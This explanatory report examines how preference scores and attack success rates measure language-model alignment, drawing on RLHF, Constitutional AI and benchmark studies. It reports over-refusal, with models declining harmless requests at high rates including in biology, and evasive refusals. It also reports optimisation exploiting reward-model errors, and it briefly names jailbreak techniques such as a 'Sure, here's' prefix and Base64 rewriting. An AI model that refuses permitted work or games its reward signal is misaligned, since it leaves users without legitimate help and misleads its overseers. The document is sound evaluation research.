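# How far human preference scores and attack success rates measure the alignment of language models

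## What preference scores and attack success rates measure in principle

Companies that build language models use "alignment" to mean getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. To show that they have succeeded, they usually report two kinds of figure. Preference scores are based on human raters, who compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. Attack success rates are based on attempts, by people or automated systems, to make the model produce something it ought to refuse. Readers tend to take higher preference scores and lower attack success rates as evidence of better alignment, but whether this is justified depends on what each figure measures.

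Raters can compare two language models by reading each one's reply to the same request, such as planning a week of cheap dinners, and picking the better reply. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which raters prefer its reply. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this method at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) preferred the trained model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Developers often convert win rates into Elo scores, a rating scale borrowed from chess.

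The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of an attacker's harmful goals that a judge counts as achieved. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests will normally decline to help someone hack into a neighbour's wifi, a request used in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). An attacker therefore alters the request, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or by rewriting it in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The judge, which may be a person, a rule, a classifier or another language model, then decides whether the reply gives the unwanted help. If it does so for 12 of 100 harmful goals, the ASR is 12%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts goals rather than attempts and so depends on how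 many attempts each goal gets.

### The signal each training method uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the same sort of comparison. Developers collect pairs of answers with a rater's choice for each pair. They then train a second model, known as a preference model or reward model, to give the chosen answer the higher score. In the version that Bai and colleagues describe, the gap between two scores r corresponds to a predicted probability:

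P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater should be equally likely to pick either one, and if one answer leads by a point, the rater should pick it about 73% of the time. In the last stage, the developers use a form of automated trial and error to adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. At that stage, the model is trained on a prediction of what a rater would pick.

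When a language model has been trained against a preference model, a high score from that same preference model shows that the optimisation worked. It is weak evidence that people like the answers, because training can exploit any error in the preference model. To check for this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained language models against one and scored them with the other. The two sets of scores agreed early in training but diverged after roughly 150,000 samples, with higher scores from the preference model used in training. Predictions from the preference model also significantly overestimated the Elo scores obtained from crowdworkers. Much of that gap arose because the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models under test, while the preference model had scored single replies at the end of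 older conversations.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, traced how the gap grows. Human labels in the quantity they needed would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans. They trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts and optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. In the simplest method, which samples n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed

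R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original's, and α and β are constants that vary with the proxy's size and data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the entire gain is gone at twice that distance. Because a model was used in place of people, the constants can't be assumed to hold for a real product. The inverted U shape seems more general, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers also found it in methods that have no separate reward model.

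Constitutional AI (CAI) replaces human judgements of harmlessness with a language model's judgements, based on a short list of written principles. Developers start with a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and have it answer prompts that people wrote to provoke harm. The model then criticises each answer against a principle and revises it, often several times, and the developers fine-tune a model on the revisions. Next, the fine-tuned model produces pairs of answers, and a language model picks the better of each pair according to one of about ten principles. The developers train a preference model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then apply reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

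Bai and colleagues evaluated the CAI models with crowdworkers, who had supplied none of the labels for harm, so the test was partly independent of the training signal. A score from the preference model used in training is the weakest evidence. Fresh choices by the same crowd are better, and choices by other people on other prompts are better still. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends supplementing any reward-model score with held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts. Attack tests are also weaker evidence when they resemble the training. The harmful prompts in CAI training came from earlier sessions in which crowdworkers baited a model, so a low ASR on prompts of that type mostly confirms that the training took effect.

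### From a word to a number

"Helpful" and "robust" are vague words, and it takes several steps to turn either into a percentage. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier divided this process into four levels in 2001, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted the levels to AI in *Position*. The table applies them to preference scores and attack success rates.

| Level | "Helpful" | "Robust" |
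|---|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the word | Solves the problem, tells the truth, wastes no time, perhaps serves the person's longer-term interests | Keeps to its limits whoever pushes, and however hard |
| Systematized concept: an explicit definition tied to things one can observe | Of two replies to a text request, the one that better completes the task without false statements | Under a stated threat model, gives no reply that breaks a written policy |
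| Instrument: the tools and procedures that produce the number | Chat screen, raters, instructions, rule for ties | List of harmful requests, attack method, judge, rule for counting attempts |
| Measurement: the number itself | A win rate of 57% | An ASR of 12% |

A threat model is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues define it probabilistically, with three parts: a criterion s for deciding which replies are undesirable, a distribution D over harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

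The scheme separates disputes about whether a definition captures what matters from disputes about whether the test matches the definition. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes validity problems in general as slippage between the levels. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Bai and colleagues did so on purpose in Anthropic's RLHF work. Their stated aim was to test a training technique, so they mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. (The definition of "helpful" in the table is therefore one possible version, not Bai and colleagues' own.) Leaving the terms open was reasonable for their purpose, but it means that the 57% reflects what those particular crowdworkers liked, with no written standard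 against which anyone could check their choices.

Missing or disputed definitions are common. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". A definition can also be precise but irrelevant. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a reply as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that anyone could apply without error but that has nothing to do with safety.

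### Estimands, reliability and validity

A definition makes it possible to say which quantity a test is after. Statisticians call the underlying quantity the estimand and the figure that a test produces the estimate. For an attack on a system L, the estimand is a probability:

α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D

α is the probability that the system's reply meets the true criterion s when the attack τ alters a harmful request P drawn from the distribution D. The reported ASR estimates α using a finite list of requests in place of D and a fallible judge in place of s. Similarly, a win rate estimates the probability that a rater from some population prefers model A's reply to model B's on a prompt from some population of prompts. This probability depends on both populations, so it can change even if the two models stay the same.

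An estimate can be unreliable or invalid. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow two questions to explain the terms: "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. They illustrate poor reliability with an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching quality scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching seldom changes that fast. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes random error of this kind, which reduces reliability, from systematic error, which reduces validity. More data reduces random error but not systematic error.

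Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, show how large systematic differences between scorers can be. They ran 13 open models on the prompts of five safety benchmarks and had every benchmark's scorer mark every answer. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of the answers unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer marked about 12%. Both scored the same stored answers, so chance variation in the models' replies cannot explain the gap, and rerunning the models would not remove it. The scorers define "unsafe" differently. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, whereas the JailbreakBench scorer looks for specific harmful details.

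Validity comes in degrees, and evidence for it comes in several forms. Two matter especially here.

A test has content validity if its items represent the domain it is supposed to cover. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts from a large comparison of attacks, each meant to violate the usage policies of major providers. Several were unobjectionable, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts under "political activities", they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Answering the acceptable prompts raises a model's attack success rate even though the model has done nothing wrong. Preference tests may also lack content validity, since the requests that paid crowdworkers think up may differ from those that customers make.

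A score has predictive validity if it forecasts something outside the test that it ought to relate to. A helpfulness score should predict whether people get their work done, and an ASR should predict how often a deployed system gives real help to people who mean harm. Evidence of this kind is harder to get. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of articles offered evidence of validity of any sort, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) considers a Norwegian public agency choosing between models for a guidance service. Its method can support a ranking of the models, but it explicitly leaves the agency to establish whether the score reflects safety in that service. Bai and colleagues did not think the 57% was necessarily representative of real-world tasks, and the comparison was not adversarial. Their work dealt with average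 behaviour and left the worst case for later. A win rate is an average, so a model can win most comparisons and still fail badly on a rare request that no rater made.

### When two figures can be compared

Most claims about alignment are comparative, such as that one model is safer than another or than its predecessor. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates (ASRs). The first, conceptual coherence, requires that it make sense to compare the estimands, the quantities the ASRs are meant to estimate. The second, measurement validity, requires each ASR to be a valid measurement of its own estimand. They also call comparable estimands necessary, so if the estimands are not comparable, the ASRs cannot be meaningfully compared even if each is a valid measurement.

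They explain the idea with a clinical trial. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% on standard care. That difference is a fact about those patients. Saying that the treatment would help other patients is an inference, which needs a statistical test. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care, the shorter period would have favored the new treatment even if it had no effect, because everyone alive at three years was also alive at two. A larger trial would measure this misleading difference more precisely but would not correct it.

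No medical journal would accept that comparison, but research on attacks contains similar ones, such as comparing a rate that counts any success in hundreds of attempts with a rate that allows only one attempt. Even when the estimands match, measurement validity can fail because a judge may make more mistakes on one system's replies than on another's. The point about side effects also applies, since an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would have a very low ASR but, as Bai and colleagues remark of such a system, would be completely useless.

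Chouldechova and colleagues argue that running the same test on two systems is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. Suppose a team runs a benchmark on its system, then runs it again on a new version some months later. In the meantime, the developers have added the benchmark's questions to the training data without the evaluators' knowledge. The newer score now partly reflects memorised answers, even though the procedure is identical. Heavy training against one preference model or one collection of attacks creates a milder form of the same problem, because the test then favours whichever system has trained on something close to it.

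Their argument against necessity uses the example of toxic speech in Canada, where a system has to work in English and French. An English word list would miss most French abuse, so a valid comparison between the languages needs different test items and probably different annotators. It also needs a single definition of toxic speech that is broad enough for both. Similar harm categories may not meet that last requirement. Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied five benchmarks that all take their harm categories from major providers' usage policies. When they swapped prompt sets and scorers, a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places in a ranking of 13, although the models at the safe and unsafe ends mostly kept their positions.

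## Choosing a baseline and stating the size of the change

When a developer reports that training halved a model's attack success rate, the meaning of the claim depends on which model the trained one is compared with. Five baselines are common. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, and it may respond to a question by repeating it or inventing more questions, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues observe in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). A prompted pretrained model is the same network with instructions and a few sample answers placed before the request. A supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model has been trained further on example answers. Developers also compare against a helpful-only model, the starting point for Constitutional AI, or against their own previous release.

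| Baseline | What a gain over it includes | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Learning to hold a conversation, plus everything that later training added | Whether a short prompt would have done as much |
| Prompted pretrained model | What training adds to good instructions | Whether a better prompt would have closed the gap |
| SFT model | The effect of preference training or CAI on a model that can already converse | Whether the result beats the best assistant built on the same network |
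| Helpful-only model | The effect of training the model to refuse | How much changes for users, who rarely had access to such a model |
| Previous release | What users will notice | Which change was responsible: data, size, training or outside filters |

### How much prompting alone recovers

The gain over a raw pretrained model is usually the largest and the least informative. One way to see how much of it needs any training is to calculate the share that a prompt recovers:

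share = (prompted score − raw score) / (trained score − raw score)

Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt with general instructions and three model answers, one of which refused a request for ways to torture a friend and offered advice instead. They tested it on pretrained models with 800 ordinary and 200 harmful requests, and had OpenAI models score the replies from 1 to 5. Meta's Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 for safety without the prompt and 4.29 with it. Meta's chat version, trained with RLHF, scored 5.00. The prompt therefore achieved 79% of the safety gain from Meta's training, and a longer prompt with eight examples achieved 99%. On helpfulness, the three-example prompt scored slightly higher than Meta's chat version, at 4.22 against 4.10.

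These results fit the same study's finding that the pretrained model's first choice of word or word fragment matched the chat model's answer at 77.7% of positions. The differences were mostly in style and in the wording of refusals and safety warnings, which are easy to teach with examples. But the harmful requests came from existing collections, and nobody had designed them to defeat this particular prompt.

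Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that the same prompt did much worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups on which GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10. On first answers, the base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 without the prompt and 6.95 with it, while Meta's trained version scored 8.27, so the prompt recovered 35% of the gain. On the follow-ups it recovered about 5%, perhaps because its examples contained no follow-up questions. Zhao and colleagues then searched for three more examples that would raise the MT-Bench score. With these added, the prompt recovered 77% of the gain on first answers. This figure favours prompting, because they chose the examples using the same score they reported.

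The baseline score also depends on generation settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At temperature zero, with a penalty on repetition, the raw Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, not far below its 7.00 with the prompt. The raw model's score varied a good deal with these settings, while the trained version's hardly changed. An evaluator who runs both models at settings that suit only the trained one will understate the baseline and overstate the effect of training.

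Prompting recovered nearly everything for safety on plain harmful requests, but around a third or less for conversation on MT-Bench, so no single percentage describes what it recovers. A developer who claims that training made a model refuse plain harmful requests should at least show that a page of instructions would not have done the same.

### A worked case: Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the CAI procedure on Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, compared with roughly 52 billion in Anthropic's original model. The baseline SFT model was Llama 3-8B fine-tuned on Alpaca-GPT4, a public collection of instructions and answers. Zhang trained this model on 10,000 of its own revised answers to harmful questions, then on 5,000 pairs of answers. GPT-4o had picked the less harmful answer in each pair. The last stage used direct preference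 optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate preference model.

On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%. There are two standard ways to state the change:

absolute reduction = 71 − 42 = 29 percentage points

relative reduction = 29 / 71 = 40.8%

In the abstract, Zhang gives only the second figure and attributes it to MT-Bench. This looks like a mistake, since MT-Bench contains no attacks and the results table names HEx-PHI.

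A relative reduction does not show the starting rate. A fall from 1% to 0.59% is also a reduction of about 41%, but it is less than half a percentage point. The relative figure also depends on which outcome is counted. The share of requests that the model resisted doubled from 29% to 58%, yet in the conclusion Zhang describes the same result as a 40% boost to harmlessness. Reporting the rates before and after the change lets readers work out whichever figure they need.

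Percentages suit the MT-Bench result even less. The average score fell from 6.05 to 5.46, which Zhang reports as a 9.8% loss of helpfulness. But the scale starts at 1, and measured from there the drop is 11.7%. Reporting it as 0.59 points on a 1-to-10 scale avoids this ambiguity.

Most of that drop came from the follow-up questions, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28. The score for first answers fell by only about 0.2. Zhang suggests that the model became less helpful because it declined toxic questions, but MT-Bench uses ordinary ones. A more likely cause is what Zhang calls model collapse, in which some answers ended by repeating the same polite closing lines. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revised answers used for training. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so its share of the loss is unknown.

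Faulty text can also distort the attack success rate. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small models on tasks such as multiple-choice science questions and then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Some models had adapted so completely to the task that they replied with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many of these replies as unsafe. Zhang's outputs were less damaged, and Zhang's paper does not name the judge, so readers cannot tell whether any errors raised or lowered the attack success rate.

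Zhang's baseline was modest, with the SFT model scoring 6.05 on MT-Bench. Zhao and colleagues measured 5.75 for the pretrained Llama-3-8B with a prompt and 7.86 for Meta's own assistant built on it. Scores from separate studies are only roughly comparable, but the gap to Meta's version is wide. Zhang's experiment shows that CAI improved a weakly trained assistant, but it doesn't test whether CAI would improve a good one. Stopping training earlier or later can also change a baseline. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the fine-tuning data and rarer after that.

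The study supports the fairly narrow claim that the procedure as a whole made this model comply with harmful requests less often than the starting model did, though it still complied with 42% of them. Zhang gives no error bars, but the claim probably holds without them. Zhang does not state the number of requests, but if there were only 100, a 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 16 to 42 points. That interval accounts only for chance in the choice of requests, not for variation between training runs, and Zhang reports just one run. Zhang also reports no result for the model after the first stage alone, so we cannot tell how much of the reduction came from the revised answers and how much from the preference pairs.

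Zhang's broader claim, that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, has little evidence to support it. The study trained a model of only one size, and Anthropic's larger model differed from it in data and training algorithm as well as size. Cleaner revisions might have prevented the repetition at 8 billion parameters too.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used a similar baseline but added a second comparison. Crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of the baseline's answers as harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds of training. The baseline, Alpaca-7B, was an SFT model they chose partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers, which made improvement easier to see, but it also left a great deal of room for improvement. Comparison with this model alone could not show whether the gain came from their method or from RLHF in general. They therefore also ran ordinary RLHF on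 the same first-round answers, using one overall preference per pair instead of separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and harmlessness improved much less.

### Why a low attack success rate needs a companion

A model that refuses everything, like the assistant that always answers "I don't know", has an attack success rate of 0%, a 100% reduction from any nonzero baseline. MT-Bench would expose such an extreme model, but it could easily miss one that refuses only requests that sound dangerous. Over-refusal tests are designed to detect that behaviour. *OR-Bench* (2024), one of the larger tests, defines over-refusal as declining to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. Its examples include a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. An older test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal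 history?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses a language model to classify each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of replies that are refusals of either kind. The final figure averages the rate on 214 XSTest prompts and the rate on 962 OR-Bench prompts, so each XSTest prompt counts more than four times as much as an OR-Bench prompt.

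XSTest has become too easy for current models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models from three developers consistently refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts. On FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the range was 15.2% to 45.2%. A developer who reports only XSTest results can therefore show almost no over-refusal even when the model still refuses many legitimate requests.

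Over-refusal can be much worse in specialist subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on prompts from biological research. On its 12 harmless prompts, each run five times, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. The published interval for Opus, 82% to 96%, is probably too narrow, because five runs of one prompt provide less information than five different prompts. Even so, a general over-refusal score is a poor guide to how often a model will refuse a biologist's harmless requests.

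Refusals can also come from outside the model, since a provider may run a separate classifier that stops a request before the model answers and another filter that checks the output. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports that, on a hard subset of OR-Bench, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the classifier. If a new release has a different filter, its refusal rate and attack success rate can both change even if the model behaves the same. This is a particular risk when the baseline is the previous release.

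Plotting safety against helpfulness puts the two costs in one picture. Dai and colleagues placed each model by its win rate against the SFT baseline on helpfulness and its win rate on harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. For comparison they trained models to maximise

R − νC

where R is the predicted helpfulness of an answer, C its predicted harm and ν a fixed weight. Seven values of ν, from 0.01 to 100, traced out a curve. At the high end the models gained harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and at the low end the reverse. Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight during training, landed beyond the curve, better on both counts than the fixed weights allowed. An attack success rate on its own cannot distinguish a method that moves a model along such a curve from one that gets past it, although only the second is a technical advance.

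A low attack success rate is often partly a sign of general caution, which seems to explain much of the difference between existing models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found a strong inverse relation between scores for refusing harmful requests and scores for answering harmless ones (over-refusal). This pattern across models doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable.

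Tests of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, have their own versions of the problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

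F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π at 52.7%, that comes to 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models tested. AgentHarm has the opposite weakness. It gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of 18 models but was one of the weakest on a test of graduate-level science. Its safety score may reflect refusals, incompetence or both. Counting refusals and testing the model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty would help to separate them.

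### When safety scores track general ability

Greater capability can make a model look safer, and on many benchmarks this is a more common problem than incompetence making a model look safe. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They reduced the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to one capability score per model, using the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

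Preference scores correlated highly with capability, at 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between answers from two anonymous models. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the preference measures behaved much like further capability tests. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to get round a model's refusals, correlated negatively with capability, from −28.4% to −42.8% depending on the attack, so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to break. Overall, about half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety.

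A preference score can be valid even if it correlates highly with ability. People prefer correct and thorough answers, so a measure of helpfulness ought to rise with ability. But this makes a higher score weak evidence that a developer's alignment methods have improved. If the new release is also larger than the old one, the score might have gone up even with the same methods.

The main objection is that such correlations do not show causation. Commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the findings, shash42 pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. An analyst could also lower the correlation by picking more models with safety training. The co-author adamk agreed that the figures do not show an intrinsic or causal link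 and that they depend on the set of models. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, questioned the paper's pairing of correlation with slope, the amount by which a benchmark rises with capability. If scores barely differ between models, developers have little improvement to advertise, even when the correlation with capability is near-perfect. Adamk largely agreed with this too.

Later studies support the caution about the choice of models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance of +0.08 on 21 models and +0.34 on a larger set of 41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their models, attacks and capability tests differed from those of Ren and colleagues, so the negative correlation in the earlier work seems specific to the models and attacks it used. Among models of similar capability, jailbreak resistance also differed considerably between developers,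 which suggests that training choices matter a good deal.

Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour matched capability rankings more closely than they matched one another. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were exceptions, and OR-Bench in particular measured something distinct from reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The concern that a score reflects capability is therefore stronger for preference scores than for refusal tests or attack success rates.

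Findings differ on whether "alignment" is a single property that all these tests could measure. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) evaluated 37 alignment behaviours and found that they form a single general factor, but Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often agreed only weakly. Method may explain part of the difference, because the 37 behaviours shared one evaluation framework. In the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues examined for this effect, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did.

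The simplest protection against safetywashing is to start both models from the same pretrained network and change only the alignment training, as Zhang did. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to this once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a more capable model is an easier way to raise the score. They prefer benchmarks designed to control for capability, and they ask the creators of new safety tests to publish how strongly scores correlate with capability.

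## Collecting human preferences: raters, prompts and instructions

The ranking of two models built on the same pretrained network can reverse if different people compare them, or if the same people follow different instructions. Anthropic's two 2022 studies, one on RLHF and one on Constitutional AI, show how this happens, because they used nearly the same method to collect preferences but gave raters different instructions. Their models are long out of date, but evaluators still collect preferences in much the same way.

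### Anthropic's protocol

In the RLHF study by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers typed messages in a chat window and saw two replies to each. They picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The study collected about four choices per conversation. To compare two models, Bai and colleagues had each model write one of the two replies at every turn.

The crowdworkers did two separate tasks. For helpfulness, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, they did red-teaming, deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The conversation then continued from that reply, so crowdworkers could find out how harmful a model's behaviour would become, but the data rarely showed what a good reply looks like once a conversation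 has become harmful. Bai and colleagues recommended that developers who want harmless models ask raters to choose the better reply instead.

Raters who write their own prompts don't have to guess what the writer wanted, but their knowledge limits what the test covers. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers probably had little programming expertise, and their conversations contained hardly any code.

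This design also makes raters hard to check. A common check is to give several people the same item and see whether they agree, but here every conversation was unique. Bai and colleagues tried having crowdworkers review one another's conversations. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so selecting raters by agreement would have penalised the more ambitious ones.

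The researchers selected raters by their writing. They started with experienced US workers on MTurk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of the roughly 20 who had produced about 80% of the data, they kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They also hired people through the freelance site Upwork. The regular group came to around 30 people, so tens of thousands of comparisons largely reflected their judgement.

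The CAI study used the same procedure to test 24 snapshots, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. Each comparison involves two snapshots, so the average snapshot took part in

2 × 8,135 / 24 ≈ 678

harmlessness comparisons, and about 856 for helpfulness. Choices within one conversation are related, so each score has less independent evidence behind it than these counts suggest.

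Crowdworkers judged the finished CAI models significantly more harmless than both RLHF models in the study, without much loss of helpfulness. One RLHF model had learned only from human labels for helpfulness, and the other from human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. CAI's supervised stage alone produced a model that was less helpful than either RLHF model and more harmful than the one that had learned from both kinds of label.

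The paper plots these scores over the course of reinforcement learning, but the curves start from different models. The CAI curves start from the model that had completed the supervised stage, whose score Bai and colleagues set to zero. The RLHF curves start from a raw pretrained model, so their rise includes learning to hold a conversation. Readers can therefore compare the heights of the curves, but not how far each one rises.

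### When the instructions changed

The RLHF study let crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant. The CAI study added an instruction that, when two replies were equally harmless, raters should prefer a thoughtful one that explained its objection to an evasive one such as "I can't answer that". Under this rule, the harmlessness gap between the helpful-only RLHF model and the helpful-and-harmless one was much smaller than in the earlier study. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the instruction, which they think raised the helpful-only model's score and lowered that of the more evasive helpful-and-harmless model.

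The raters also came from a different supplier (Surge AI), the pretrained models were better, and RLHF started directly from those models, skipping an intermediate stage used in the earlier study. Nobody had the same raters judge the same replies under both instructions, which would have shown how much the instructions mattered.

The two papers also describe the earlier task differently. The CAI paper says raters were asked to choose the more harmless reply, whereas the RLHF paper says red-teamers picked the more harmful one. Which reply raters are asked to pick doesn't affect the ranking of a single pair, but it changes what they see next, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it may have contributed to the evasiveness.

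A rule that only breaks ties can still move a score a long way. Suppose raters find both replies equally harmless in a share t of pairs. The helpful-and-harmless model's win rate over the helpful-only model is then

win rate = (1 − t)w + te

where w is its share of wins when one reply is clearly more harmful, and e is its share of wins when neither is. Take t = 60% and w = 90% as invented figures. If raters lean towards the cautious reply in the tied pairs, so that e = 60%, the win rate is 72%. If the instruction turns them against it and e falls to 30%, the win rate is 54%. The models are the same in both cases, and so are the raters' verdicts on harmful replies.

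### Harmlessness and evasiveness

The CAI study, in which the workforce and the pretrained models stayed the same, provides some evidence for the effect of the instruction. Besides the comparisons, Bai and colleagues used an absolute harmfulness scale from 0 to 4. The ratings came from earlier sessions in which a crowdworker tried to make a single model say something harmful, then rated how successful the attempt was. The researchers trained a language model to predict these ratings and used it to score 256 replies to each of 64 hand-picked prompts.

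On this scale, the helpful-and-harmless RLHF model became steadily less harmful during training, but its harmlessness score from the crowdworkers' comparisons fell in the later stages. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was growing more evasive, which the raters had been told to penalise. The model's training labels were collected before raters received that instruction and probably rewarded evasiveness.

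Crowdworkers may use the absolute scale differently, with one giving a 2 where another would give a 3, and Bai and colleagues warn that such habits may distort the scores. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because a rater only has to say which of two replies is worse. The absolute scores also include the errors of the model that predicts them, and the 16,384 replies per snapshot come from only 64 prompts.

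Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, found the same conflict in a more controlled comparison. They trained three 175-billion-parameter models from the same partly trained helpful-only model, using the same training prompts. One was an ordinary Constitutional AI model. The other two learned from AI judgements of what would be best for humanity, and one of these also learned from human labels for helpfulness.

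Raters again had instructions to penalize evasiveness when both replies were harmless. They judged the ordinary CAI model slightly more harmless than the humanity-trained model with helpfulness labels. The model without those labels matched the CAI model halfway through training, then became evasive and scored worse. On the absolute scale, however, both humanity-trained models were less harmful than the CAI model, and the evasive one was the least harmful. Kundu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the treatment of evasive replies. The measures also differ in other ways, since one used live conversations and the other a fixed list of prompts. This is still firmer evidence than the comparison between the two 2022 papers, because both measures scored the same models.

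There are good reasons to penalise evasiveness. Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. A reply that explains its objection is more useful and shows the user how the model reached its decision. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that gave such replies, so they had reason to ask raters to prefer them. But the resulting "harmlessness" score also measures how the model refuses. A developer who would be content with curt refusals could choose the wrong model by relying on that score.

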